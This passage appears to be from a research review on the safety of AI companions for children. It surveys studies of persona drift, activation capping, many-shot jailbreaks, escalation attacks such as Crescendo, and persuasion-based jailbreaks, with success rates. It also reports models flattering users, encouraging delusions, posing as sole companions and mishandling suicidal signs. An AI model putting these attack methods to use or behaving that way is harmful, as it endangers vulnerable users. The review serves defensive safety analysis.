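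The cleanest way to test for drift would be to ask the model the same question at different points in a conversation. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) do this in *ContextEcho*, using 57 real coding sessions donated by developers, some more than 2,000 user turns long. They copy the context at a chosen point, tell the model to set the task aside, ask it an unrelated question, and discard the copy. For comparison, they ask the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounds like a careful assistant. The drift gap is the score after filler minus the score after the real session.

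Of 23 models given one long session, 17 had a gap of at least 0.30. Across the 57 sessions, the gap was already present at the earliest points measured, and it shrank slightly afterwards. Earlier conversation therefore influences a reply to an unrelated question, but a longer conversation did not produce more drift.

When a session exceeds a coding tool's length limit, the tool replaces older parts with a summary. Ding and colleagues examined 169 of these summaries and found that, on average, they neither reset the drift nor made it worse. An app like Bracken's, which stores a summary of each day's chat, may therefore carry drift from one day to the next.

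The drift in *ContextEcho* is mild, and its size is uncertain. A typical drifted answer names a favourite programming language, where a fresh model says it has no preferences. Across all the sessions, the average gap for Claude Sonnet 5 was 0.165 points, but the average was above zero with some of the five judge models and below zero with others. The drift may also not be movement along the Assistant Axis. Lu and colleagues saw little movement in coding conversations, and Ding and colleagues did not reproduce the change in answers when they steered a model along the one axis they tested.

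The gap varies among newer models. In an extension from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the largest gap at 1.20 points, GPT-6 was close to zero, and Claude Fable 5.1 fell in between. The extension measured behaviour because outsiders cannot read the activations of closed models.

This evidence mostly supports the second premise of the case against relying on a character card, that the model works out its character afresh at each reply. It also makes that premise less alarming, because a model that responds mainly to what the child is saying now can recover when she changes the subject. For the same reason, a time limit alone would do little about drift. The model may still drift in a real conversation, because a sad child tends to send another sad message, especially if the last reply encouraged her to, and each one keeps the model away from its default.

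### Distance and harm

Lu and colleagues used two-turn conversations to test whether characters further from the default assistant are less safe. In the first turn, a system prompt gave the model one of the 275 roles and the user asked a harmless question. In the second, the user asked one of 440 harmful questions. The further the model's first reply was from the default, the more often its second reply was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52.

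A correlation of that size means position explains 15% to 27% of the variation in harm. Most of the rest depends on other factors, including which character the model plays. The angel and demon characters are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Replies near the assistant end very rarely led to harm. Lu and colleagues take this to mean that leaving the default persona makes harmful traits possible but not inevitable.

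Characters chosen for their harmfulness have a much larger effect. The team tested 1,100 prompts from a collection of persona-based attacks, which tell a model to play someone who would go along with a harmful request. The attacks produced harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. The same requests without a character succeeded 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. At least in these three models, a few sentences describing a character were enough to undo most trained refusals. An operator who writes a kind character card relies on the same mechanism to make the model safer, but on platforms where users write the characters, users can also use it to make the model less safe.

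In these experiments, a role prompt set the model's position, so they do not measure harm from drift during a conversation. The evidence linking drift to harm comes from three longer case studies. In one, Qwen encouraged a simulated user's delusions about an awakening AI. In the other two, Qwen and Llama offered themselves to distressed users as their only companion and failed to respond safely to signs of suicidal thinking. The models' positions fell as these conversations went on. The cases show that drift and serious harm can occur together, but three chosen examples cannot establish how often.

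### Activation capping

If a low position contributes to the harm, holding the position up should reduce it. Lu and colleagues' method for this is activation capping, which changes the activations only when they fall below a set level on the axis:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $h$ is the activation at one layer, $v$ is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the position of $h$ along the axis, and $\tau$ is the lowest position allowed. When the position is above $\tau$, the minimum is zero and $h$ does not change. When it is below, the formula adds just enough of $v$ to raise the position to $\tau$.

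Suppose an activation had two numbers instead of several thousand, and let $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, $\tau = 3$ and $h = (2, 1)$. The position of $h$ is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$, which is 1 below the limit. The formula therefore adds $1 \times v$ and gives $h = (2.6, 1.8)$, whose position is $1.56 + 1.44 = 3$. The part of $h$ at right angles to the axis stays the same, so in principle the reply keeps its content while its character changes. An activation of $(3, 2)$ has position 3.4, so the formula would leave it unchanged.

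The best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, with $\tau$ close to the default assistant's average position. They cut harmful responses to the persona-based attacks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, puts the reduction at roughly 50% in its summary for general readers. When the team replayed the user messages from the case studies, the capped models stayed supportive but pointed the users towards other people.

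This is the best evidence that position on the axis helps cause the harm rather than just accompanying it. The size of the cut is probably somewhat overstated, because the team chose the settings based on how well they worked against the same kind of attack. Even a 60% cut, applied to success rates of 65% to 89%, would leave the attacks working roughly a quarter to a third of the time.

Capping requires access to a model's internals, so a toymaker that rents a model over the internet cannot use it unless the developer offers it. Adding text to the conversation is simpler. Ding and colleagues inserted an exchange of about 78 tokens before their question to remind the model that it was an AI assistant without preferences, and scores returned almost to the maximum for nearly all the models. Restating the instructions late in the context worked equally well on those questions. An operator could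 try the same with the rules on a card, but reminding a model that it is an AI assistant is very different from reminding it that it is a fox with two rules about secrets.

### A companion starts somewhere else

Unlike a children's product, the models in the drift runs had no system prompt, so they began as the default assistant and moved away from it. Bracken begins as a cheeky fox, much nearer to the bards and tricksters than to the analysts. A tutor character would start closer to the default. The experiments do not show whether emotional talk would move Bracken further from the default, move it closer, or leave it where it is.

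Research on assigned characters describes movement in the opposite direction. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues in which LLaMA-2-70B, talking to itself, drifted significantly within eight rounds. In its review of earlier work, *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) gives the proposed explanation that the system prompt carries less weight as the conversation grows. It also reports that models gradually lose the constraints that users set and fall back on their default habits.

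If Bracken fell back on the default and became a polite general assistant, it would be less appealing as a fox character, but it would keep the refusals it learned in post-training. It would lose the rules that exist only on the card. Its rule against keeping secrets from parents is therefore at risk whether it drifts toward a general assistant or toward a more dramatic storybook fox, since neither persona gives the model any particular reason to follow it.

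Distance from the default does not by itself make Bracken dangerous either. The fox is closer in spirit to the angel than to the demon, and a playful character may be harmless as long as it matches its card. An operator needs to know whether Bracken drifts from the character on that card, which the Assistant Axis was not built to measure.

Capping at the assistant's usual position would probably affect nearly every reply from a fox character. The character might survive, since the capped Qwen still accepted the role of information broker while steering its answers towards legal alternatives. But none of the four ability tests measured whether a model could stay in character for a child. An operator with access to the weights could instead measure Bracken's usual position and set the limit there, but would have to repeat the measurements for every character.

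The axis also changes with language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted it in 31 languages from Qwen3-32B, one of the original models. Their English axis closely replicated the published one, with a cosine similarity of 0.964, where 1 means the same direction. The other languages ranged from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili. In all 30 of them, the ordinary assistant fell below the limit that Lu and colleagues had set for English, so the English cap would alter normal replies. Machine translation without human checks may account for some of the differences, but a company selling one toy in several countries could not assume that a safeguard tuned in English works the same way elsewhere.

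Training the character into the weights also outperforms steering, according to Lambert, but it costs more than using a card. A toy with one character could justify that cost more easily than a platform with thousands.

### The same trait can help or hurt

If some characters are safer than others, an operator might choose a kind and agreeable one for a child's companion. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether such traits protect a model. They gave seven open models system prompts based on the five traits of a standard personality framework, including agreeableness, and ran three automated attacks with 50 harmful requests. They prepared each attack against the model without a personality and then reused it unchanged, so only the system prompt differed.

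The table shows the percentage of requests for which the attack succeeded, first without a personality and then with the agreeable one. It covers four of the seven models.

| Model | PAIR attack | LAA attack | AutoDAN attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4 → 0 | 2 → 10 | 16 → 18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 → 2 | 90 → 52 | 54 → 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 → 14 | 92 → 96 | 86 → 82 |
| Mistral-7B | 16 → 12 | 98 → 98 | 8 → 18 |

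The agreeable personality lowered the attack success rate in nine of the 21 combinations of model and attack, raised it in six and left it unchanged in six. It made Llama-3.1-8B much safer, which accounts for nearly all of the average fall. In the other models, many of the differences were only a handful of requests out of 50, and the personality offered little protection that an operator could rely on.

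Conscientiousness, another trait that sounds protective, raised the success rate of the LAA attack on Llama-2-7B from 2% to 58%, but made almost no difference to the same model under the other two attacks. Park and colleagues conclude that no trait is safe or unsafe in itself and that the effect depends on the combination of character, model and attack.

Everyday roles had similar effects, though nothing in their descriptions invites harm. Park and colleagues took 15 role prompts from a public collection and tested them on two Llama-2 models with the LAA attack. The larger model complied with 14% of requests without a role, 64% as a philosophy tutor and 4% as a performance engineer. In the smaller model, all 15 roles raised the rate above its 2% baseline, and the creative writing coach role raised it to 86%.

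These results are somewhat weaker evidence about children's products because the models are small and mostly several generations old, every test was a single exchange, and children do not run optimised attacks on their toys. When Park and colleagues made the harmful requests without an attack, the models refused all of them under every personality. A card is therefore unlikely to make even a weak model comply with a blunt harmful request. The experiment did not test requests like Maya's, which look harmless but break a rule found only in the card.

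Even rewording a character's prompt changed how often an attack succeeded. In the larger Llama-2 model, the LAA attack succeeded 6% of the time against the original agreeable prompt, but an average of 18.4% of the time against ten paraphrases with nearly the same meaning. A company that rewrote Bracken's card to make the fox funnier would need to run its safety tests again, even if it left both rules unchanged.

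## Many-shot jailbreaks and learning from the conversation

A character card is only the start of the text that steers a companion. After a few turns, most of that text is conversation, much of it the companion's own replies. Language models tend to continue the patterns in their context, so those replies act as examples of how the companion behaves.

In in-context learning, a model picks up a task from examples in its context without any change to its weights. If the context pairs cat with *chat*, dog with *chien* and horse with *cheval*, and the next line contains only "bird", the model will very probably add *oiseau*, although nobody asked for a translation. This ability is mostly useful. If Bracken the fox answers two of a child's riddles in rhyme, the third answer will probably rhyme too.

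### Hundreds of bad examples

At the start of 2023, a typical model could take in about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. A year later, some could take in a million. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) showed that longer inputs made a new attack possible. In a many-shot jailbreak, the attacker fills the context with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with requests it should refuse, until the model continues the pattern.

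Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. On yes-or-no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy, about 128 examples were enough to make all five models in the study (Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B) give the harmful answers.

The decline in resistance followed a simple curve, a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\text{harmful reply} \mid n \text{ examples})\right] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

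$P$ is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful reply after $n$ bad examples, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many requests. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so with the minus sign the left-hand side measures resistance, which is high when the harmful reply is very unlikely and zero when it is certain. Resistance never falls below $K$, and $C$ is the resistance above that floor after one example. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly further examples reduce resistance. If $K$ is zero, plotting resistance against $n$ with both axes logarithmic gives a straight line, with its height set by $C$ and its slope by $\alpha$.

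Anil and colleagues found the same kind of curve on harmless tasks, such as trivia questions, where more examples make correct answers more likely. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger exponents, so it took fewer bad examples to jailbreak them. Both results suggest that the attack exploits ordinary in-context learning, which would make the vulnerability hard to remove without making the model less useful.

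### Starting level and exponent

Standard safety training raised $C$ but left $\alpha$ unchanged. A harmful reply became less likely at the outset, but each further example eroded the model's resistance as quickly as before. This held for both supervised training, where the model imitates good answers, and reinforcement learning, where it earns rewards for them. Anil and colleagues got the same result when they trained models on the attack itself, using attacks of up to ten examples.

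To see what this means for an attacker, take an exponent of 0.5 and a floor of zero, so that resistance is $C/\sqrt{n}$. Suppose the attack works once resistance falls to 1, which corresponds to a probability of about 37%. The number of examples it needs is

$$n^* = \left(\frac{C}{1}\right)^{1/\alpha} = C^2$$

With a starting level of 8, the attacker needs 64 examples. If training doubles the starting level to 16, the attacker needs 256, four times as many. If training instead halves the exponent to 0.25 and leaves the starting level at 8, the attacker needs 4,096. With an exponent of zero, no number of examples is enough. These values are illustrative, but they show why Anil and colleagues emphasized the exponent.

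A higher starting level may still be enough for a product, because a context can hold only so many examples. Anil and colleagues accept this for models with limited contexts, but warn that an attacker can combine the method with another jailbreak that lowers the starting level again. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary for general readers, reports that training against the attack "merely delayed" it. KIDBench found a similar pattern on a much smaller scale: stating the child's age raised the quality of replies without significantly slowing their decline.

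### A claim to have flattened the curve

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) reported more hopeful results in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, where they tested two measures. The first was fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 conversations, including some attacks that ended in a proper reply. The second was input cleaning, in which the operator removes any markers from a user's message that would make invented exchanges look like real turns. Each measure flattened the curve somewhat, and the two together worked best.

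The table covers tests without input cleaning and gives the percentage of replies that one judge model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rated appropriate. The longest attacks had 48 examples, or 28 for the third set of harmful questions.

| Bad behaviour in the examples | No examples | 4 examples | Longest attack | Longest attack, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful questions, set 1 | 95 | 96 | 56 | 98 |
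| Answering harmful questions, set 2 | 99 | 94 | 71 | 99 |
| Answering harmful questions, set 3 | 99 | 97 | 79 | 96 |
| Insulting the user | 98 | 58 | 4 | 100 |

The fine-tuned model could learn a harmless task from examples as well as the original model, which suggests that a defence need not damage in-context learning. But in long, friendly conversations, judges preferred the original model's replies.

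Ackerman and Panickssery think their result differs from the earlier one because their training data included attacks altered to get past input cleaning. The length of the training attacks may also matter. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten examples and tested on up to 30, while Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 65 and tested on no more than 48, so they never tested their model on attacks longer than those in its training. They also used a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and limited its context to 8,192 tokens. On the first set of harmful questions, the model's resistance still fell slightly as the attacks grew longer, even after fine-tuning, and they estimate that it would fail at around 256 examples. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have made the attack require more examples rather than prevented it, though on the other sets the decline stopped.

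Of the two defenses, fine-tuning is the useful one for a companion. Input cleaning removes fake turns from a user's message, but the companion's own bad replies are real turns, so they stay in the conversation.

### Whether length alone weakens safety

A child's conversation can be very long without containing one bad reply, so it matters whether harmful examples or length alone weakens a model's safety. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, about as long as a novel. The attack's success depended mainly on the length of the context rather than on whether they filled it with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples. Harmless questions and answers weakened the Llama models' safety even more than harmful ones did, and meaningless filler text also worked.

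Success also didn't rise steadily. It peaked early, at around 500 to 1,000 tokens, then fell and rose again as the context filled up, which doesn't fit a power law. But most of these runs began with an instruction to take on a role hostile to safety. With an ordinary safe instruction, the models mostly resisted until the context was nearly full. A kind character card is much more like the safe instruction, so the alarming results from the runs with the hostile instruction are weak evidence about Bracken.

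*Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models carried out harmful requests as the amount of harmless text around the request grew. The rate rose from 23.7% to 58.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 23.7% to 42.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 23% to 29% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. For Mistral-7B it fell slightly, from 58% to 54.5%. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, text on an unrelated subject had much less effect. The effect also shrank when the request came after the long text, which is where a child's newest message always is.

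Results are equally mixed for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. *When Refusals Fail* (2025), a study with up to 200,000 tokens of padding, reports that at the same length, some agents refused harmful requests more often and others less often. A longer context can weaken safety, but how much depends on the model and on what the context contains, so an operator can't judge the risk from the number of tokens alone.

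### One safe example at the end

If a model can learn from examples to comply with harmful requests, it might also learn to refuse them the same way. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added one fixed example of a refusal after the user's request, without changing the model. The table shows the percentage of many-shot attacks that succeeded on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

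| Model | No defence | One safe example at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5 | 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5 | 4.2 |

Chen and colleagues label these as results for 32 examples, but elsewhere they describe the first two undefended figures as peaks from runs with up to 256 examples, so it is unclear how many examples produced them. The defence only slightly increased wrong refusals on one test, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 9.2% of harmless requests, up from 9.0%.

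Their explanation builds on the activations described in the previous section. As they added bad examples, from one to 16, the activations for the same harmful request moved step by step from the region where the model refuses towards the region of harmless requests. They argue that each example in the context has roughly the effect of a small step of training on that example, and that the safe example is a step in the opposite direction:

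$$\Delta Z \approx \Delta Z_{\text{harm}} + \Delta Z_{\text{safe}}$$

Here $\Delta Z$ is the total shift in the activations, and the other two terms are the shifts due to the bad examples and the safe one. This sum can't fully explain the defence, because a sum doesn't depend on order and the defence depends on it heavily. Attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 58.0% of the time with the safe example at the start of the context, 42.5% with it in the middle, and 4.2% with it at the end.

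Anil and colleagues had found something similar. Refusals at the start of a 205-example attack reduced its success rate only from 61% to 54%, while warnings both before and after the prompt reduced it to 2%. A character card also normally comes at the start. The comparison is loose because a card contains instructions rather than examples, but an operator still has good reason to repeat the important rules near the end.

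The defence may also work less well for the most important rules on a child's card. Chen and colleagues think one refusal can outweigh dozens of bad examples because post-training has given the model a strong, concentrated habit of refusing. Post-training probably hasn't given it a comparable habit of refusing to keep a child's secrets from her parents.

### Newer models

In these many-shot tests, attacks on the better models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, succeeded only 10.7% and 12.1% of the time, even with 256 examples and no defence. Earlier attacks on Claude 2.0 succeeded 61% of the time with 205 examples, although on a different set of requests. All three models now have successors, which may well resist better.

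The nearest evidence for current models concerns relational harm. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had other models write replies in real conversations between adults and ChatGPT, leaving ChatGPT's earlier replies in the context. They checked the new replies for behaviour such as flattery, pretending to be human and posing as a substitute for human company. Grok-4.7 failed 20.1% of these checks, compared with 13.8% on opening messages, and GPT-6 Astra failed 24.0%, compared with 19.2%.

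The increase doesn't prove that models copied ChatGPT's lapses, because a check counted as failed if any one of several replies failed it, and the researchers had picked conversations in which ChatGPT went wrong after a clean start. The rankings of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 do hint at copying. They fell from fifth and sixth on opening messages to 11th and 14th in the longer conversations, mainly because the two models flattered users and imitated human speech far more often there. Models can easily pick up tone from earlier replies, but Huang and colleagues did not test that explanation.

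### From the attack to a companion's lapses

No child is going to fill a companion's context with 256 invented exchanges. The plain attack isn't even possible in an ordinary chat app, which doesn't let users write the assistant's side of the history. The attack bears on companions only through a longer argument:

1. A companion's earlier replies stay in its context.
2. A model learns from replies in its context, whether or not it wrote them.
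3. It learns from lapses as well as from good replies.
4. A handful of lapses is enough to make the next one likelier.

Most products meet the first condition. The best controlled evidence for the second and third comes from an arithmetic task. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of common words, each with a number. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. They then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers were wrong. They scored each answer only on whether it updated the previous total correctly, so one mistake did not automatically make the next answer wrong.

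The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Accuracy was also somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start when the history had no errors, so length alone did some harm, and errors that appeared to be the model's own added to it. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of past errors self-conditioning. It occurred even in larger models, but not in thinking models, which reason in writing before they answer.

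Huang and colleagues found that thinking did not reduce relational failures in Claude Opus 4.6, which failed about 31% of checks with or without it. But they ran that comparison on opening messages, where there are no earlier lapses to copy, so it doesn't show whether thinking would stop one lapse from leading to another.

A few earlier mistakes can be enough to influence a model, at least on factual questions. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested models with two, five and ten wrong answers already in the context, and more than 75% of the wrong answers they then gave repeated one of those mistakes. Some of that is chance, because a multiple-choice question has few wrong answers. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), a wrong draft generally still influenced models on one number puzzle even when they had correctly recognised that it was wrong, although one family of models recovered well. A companion that apologises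 for a lapse may therefore still be influenced by it.

None of this is about safety, which matters because post-training gives a model a good deal of resistance to dangerous requests but no particular resistance to wrong sums.

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) tested three open models (GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B). Each model talked to a second copy of itself that played a persistent user with a harmful aim, either about medical advice or about weapons. A guard model labelled every reply, and the conversations continued after unsafe replies. The share of safe replies fell from 85–100% at the first reply to 38–61% at the sixth and 15–44% at the 51st. These rates are for single replies, so the greater chance of at least one unsafe reply in a longer conversation can't explain the decline.

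The simulated user's messages became safer over time while the model's replies kept getting worse. Salmani and Lewis take this as a sign that the model's own earlier concessions were leading it to make more. They are rightly cautious, since a message that looks harmless on its own can still ask for more of the same. They also never removed a concession to see whether the next reply improved, so their result is consistent with self-conditioning but does not isolate it as the cause.

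### Few examples, and most of them good

The fourth step, that a handful of lapses is enough, is the weakest. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, and the Llama results for harmful questions barely changed after four. But four insulting examples reduced the share of appropriate replies from 98% to 58%. A model can apparently resist many examples of a grave harm and still pick up a change of manner almost immediately.

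The power law allows for this. With an exponent of 0.5, if a request that the model strongly resists takes 256 examples to succeed, one with an eighth of the starting resistance takes four. The model's starting resistance to breaking rules that exist only on a character card is likely to be low. If so, a handful of lapses would not threaten a companion's refusal to describe weapons, but could greatly weaken a rule such as Bracken's about secrets.

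A child's conversation also differs from the attack in its share of bad replies. All of the attack's examples are bad, while a companion might lapse in only one reply out of fifty. Sinha and colleagues' results suggest that this proportion matters, since accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Some conversations in *TAF-MED* also became safe again after an unsafe reply, so one lapse does not commit a model to more.

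Good replies also serve as examples, and some evidence suggests that they help. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) reports that explicit refusals can make later refusals more likely. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models assigned a character initially answered more harmful requests than the same models without one, but they refused more as the conversation went on and ended up closer to the models without a character. This is reassuring about general refusals but not about a card's own rules.

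Other results point the other way. After Anil and colleagues trained a model against the attack, further examples of good behaviour added almost nothing. Kim and colleagues found that harmless questions and answers made the Llama models easier to attack. They suggest that the models learned from these examples simply to answer whatever came next.

These findings are easier to reconcile if we distinguish two kinds of safe reply. A refusal gives the model an example of refusing, while a friendly answer to a harmless request gives it an example of going along with the user. Nearly all of a companion's replies are of the second kind. By the time Maya asks Bracken to hide the broken bowl from her mother, the fox has given no unsafe replies, but it has gone along with every one of her secrets. A conversation full of safe replies can therefore still prepare a companion poorly for a request it should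 refuse.

An operator could measure how much this matters by making two copies of a real conversation that differ in one earlier reply. Bracken promises to keep a secret in one copy and gently declines in the other. Both copies end with the same new request. The effect of that one reply is the difference in how often Bracken agrees across many conversations.

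## Gradual escalation by attackers and by ordinary children

Maya made five harmless moves before she asked Bracken, the fox, to keep the broken bowl a secret from her mother. People who attack language models build up to a request in much the same way, but on purpose. In gradual escalation, a user makes a series of requests, each going slightly further than the last, and ends with one the model would have refused at the start.

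Mark Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft described the technique in 2024 and called it Crescendo. A related attack from 2025, FITD, is named after the foot-in-the-door sales trick of asking for something small first. *PsychJail* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites both as evidence that gradual escalation works.

Gradual escalation needs only a handful of turns and no invented exchanges, unlike a many-shot jailbreak. The model writes all its own replies, so the method works in any ordinary chat app, and removing fake turns from a user's message doesn't stop it. The context contains few examples of the model giving in, but in the latest one it agreed to something only slightly milder than the new request.

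### Why every step can pass

A check applied to each message separately would pass "Make this one a den secret too", because only the earlier turns in Maya's chat make it a problem.

Escalation can also get past a companion that reads the whole conversation, if it compares each request with the last one. Let $d_t$ be how far the request at turn $t$ goes beyond ordinary talk, on a scale from 0 to 10, and suppose the companion would refuse a request at 8 if it came first. If it instead accepts anything at most $\delta$ beyond the previous request, then after $t$ turns a user can reach

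$$d_t = t\,\delta$$

With $\delta = 2$, the user reaches 8 on the fourth turn without taking a large step. No developer writes such a rule, but a model that continues the pattern of its own replies can behave as if it had one. Scoring every request against a fixed limit would stop the fourth step only if the wording of that request alone showed how far it went, which it often doesn't.

Filters can also underestimate how serious content is. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that this was usually why its classifiers had let through some content they should have blocked. Giving a filter the whole conversation helps with escalation, but it can miss more when the conversation is long. According to Straight Arrow's *Why some chatbots keep talking when they’ve stopped making sense*, Anthropic's researchers found that even frontier models missed subtly dangerous actions up to 30 times more often when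 these came near the end of a long interaction.

### When the first message is enough

Feng and colleagues' own attack is the best evidence against the importance of gradual build-up. They trained a small model to choose among 40 persuasion techniques from social psychology, then allowed it up to five turns to get a harmful answer from each of four open models. The table shows the percentage of 543 harmful requests that had succeeded by each turn. The last column, calculated from the others, covers only requests that failed at the first turn.

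| Model | By turn 1 | By turn 2 | By turn 3 | Succeeded at turn 2 after failing at turn 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.2 | 78.3 | 79.7 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.5 | 90.4 | 92.6 | 67 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 64.3 | 79.9 | 81.2 | 44 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.2 | 91.0 | 93.6 | 76 |

Between 63% and 71% of the requests succeeded with the first message, before the conversation could escalate. For these models, the way the attacker framed a request mattered more than the length of the conversation. Extra turns don't by themselves make an attack strong. One older multi-turn method in the same comparison succeeded 5.8% of the time on average, while the best single-message method reached 63.6%.

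The attacker's training reward for a success at turn $t$ was proportional to $1/t$, so it learned to make its strongest attempt in the first turn. The second and third turns still added 12 to 30 percentage points to the success rate.

Some of that gain probably comes from having another try rather than from escalation. On Qwen2.5-7B, the second message worked about as often as the first. On Mistral-7B it worked more often, even though the easiest requests had already succeeded, so the first exchange may have made the model more compliant. On the other two models it worked less often. Escalation seems to help on some models without being necessary on any.

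All four models are small and date from 2024. Escalation may matter more against a newer model that resists a well-framed opening. Untrained pressure also seems to work more slowly. In CompanionEval, only about a sixth of the seven-turn dialogues that went wrong did so at the first turn.

The techniques that worked are somewhat relevant to children's products. Storytelling succeeded in 63% of the attacker's attempts on Qwen2.5-7B, 47% on Gemma-2-9B and 38% on Llama-3.1-8B. On the Llama model, appeals to shared values succeeded 2% of the time, and affirmation never worked. A group of techniques based on commitment and relationships, including the foot-in-the-door technique, accounted for 7.8% of the successes on Mistral-7B and at most 2.5% on the other models.

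These rates suggest that a story can be enough without a gradual build-up. Maya's den may matter more as a story in which secrets are good than as the start of a long escalation, and she could have set up that story in her first message. An operator who watched only for slow escalation would miss a story introduced that way. The rates don't show that friendship is a weak form of pressure, because the attacker chose its own techniques and never tried some relevant ones, such as appeals to loyalty.

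### Whether a child counts as an attacker

An attacker wants something the model should refuse, hides that aim and chooses each message to get closer to it. Maya isn't an attacker in any ordinary sense, because she didn't invent the den to extract a promise about a bowl.

The model has no direct access to that difference. If Maya and an attacker typed the same messages, each would have the same chance of getting a bad reply. A developer can train the model to infer intent from the conversation, but an attacker's imitation of a child's innocent conversation may be identical to a real one.

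In practice, attackers and ordinary children type different things. Feng and colleagues' attacker went through 500 rounds of training to find out what worked, while a nine-year-old is easily distracted. Attack success rates therefore overstate how often a child would draw seriously dangerous content out of the same model. They are also a poor guide to how well rules that exist only on a character card hold up, because these attacks don't target such rules and a child can put pressure on them without any skill, as Maya did with Bracken's rule about secrets.

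Some users fall in between. The ToyTalk children kept pressing whenever a toy misunderstood, refused or ignored them, and teenagers may well test a companion for fun. Deng and colleagues interviewed 16 adults who used role-play companions, and some described deliberately testing how far a character would go. Others described the companion escalating instead. One said that characters sometimes became sexual when the user wasn't looking for that.

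Testing a child's companion with hostile users is reasonable because it shows how the product behaves at its worst, but the companion shouldn't treat its actual users as hostile. Maya has just admitted to breaking something, so she needs a kind refusal, though a flat one would be fine for an attacker.

### Five ordinary kinds of pressure

Two tendencies in the companion add to any escalation by the child. The companion tends to stay in character, which for Bracken means being playful, cheeky and a good friend. It also tends to be sycophantic, agreeing with users and telling them what they want to hear.

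The most innocent escalation comes from curiosity. Maya asks what foxes eat, then how they catch it, then whether it hurts the mouse, then what happens when people die. Each question follows naturally from the last answer, and an adult would probably answer several of them before slowing down. The fox character hunts, so it has an in-character reason to supply more detail, and it would be a less fun friend if it suddenly stopped answering.

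A child who keeps asking "why?" adds nothing new to the conversation but gives the companion more chances to fail, even if its behavior doesn't drift. Sycophancy could also make the companion more likely to give in each time, because asking again suggests that the last answer disappointed the child. To explain a refusal honestly, Bracken may have to describe part of what it was refusing to discuss.

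Role-play gives the companion an excuse to comply with harmful requests, but it can still refuse in character. The characters on a platform that Deng and colleagues built usually went along with violence and harassment, and generally didn't refuse when self-harm came up in a story. But they refused explicit sexual requests and hate speech while staying in character, often with a joke or a change of subject. Bracken, for example, could declare that den rules cover treasure and badgers but never broken bowls.

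A companion can also mistake something real for play. OpenAI wrote that if a user said they felt invincible after two nights without sleep, ChatGPT might take this for a game and reinforce the belief by exploring it with curiosity. If Maya says in the den that she isn't going home tonight, Bracken's model has to work out whether she is still telling a story, when nearly everything else in its context suggests that she is.

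When a child is distressed, agreement can be mistaken for comfort. If Maya says that nobody at school likes her, the agreeable reply is that they don't deserve her, and Bracken may next promise to always be there. Straight Arrow describes research in which chatbots made definitive promises of this sort to users with signs of mental illness in 88% of cases on average, after about nine turns. That definition of failure is strict, since one overconfident reassurance counts. But a child might expect just such a promise from a character whose card calls it her good friend.

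A child's wish for secrecy can combine all of these pressures. The secret is part of a game, keeping it tests the fox's loyalty, and the child may be afraid of what will happen if it gets out. Bracken can please her by agreeing in one word, while refusing well takes several sentences and disappoints a friend. Of the five pressures, this one is the most likely to make Bracken break a rule on the card, even when the conversation contains nothing dangerous.

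### Adults with role-play companions

Deng and colleagues followed 102 Australian adults for 14 days. For the first seven days, participants chatted for about ten minutes a day with a character they had chosen from 500 popular ones, which the team had rebuilt on GPT-4.1. They didn't chat for the other seven. The team ran all 17,305 exchanges through OpenAI's moderation tool and checked the flagged ones by hand. About 17% kept a flag, nearly always for violence or harassment.

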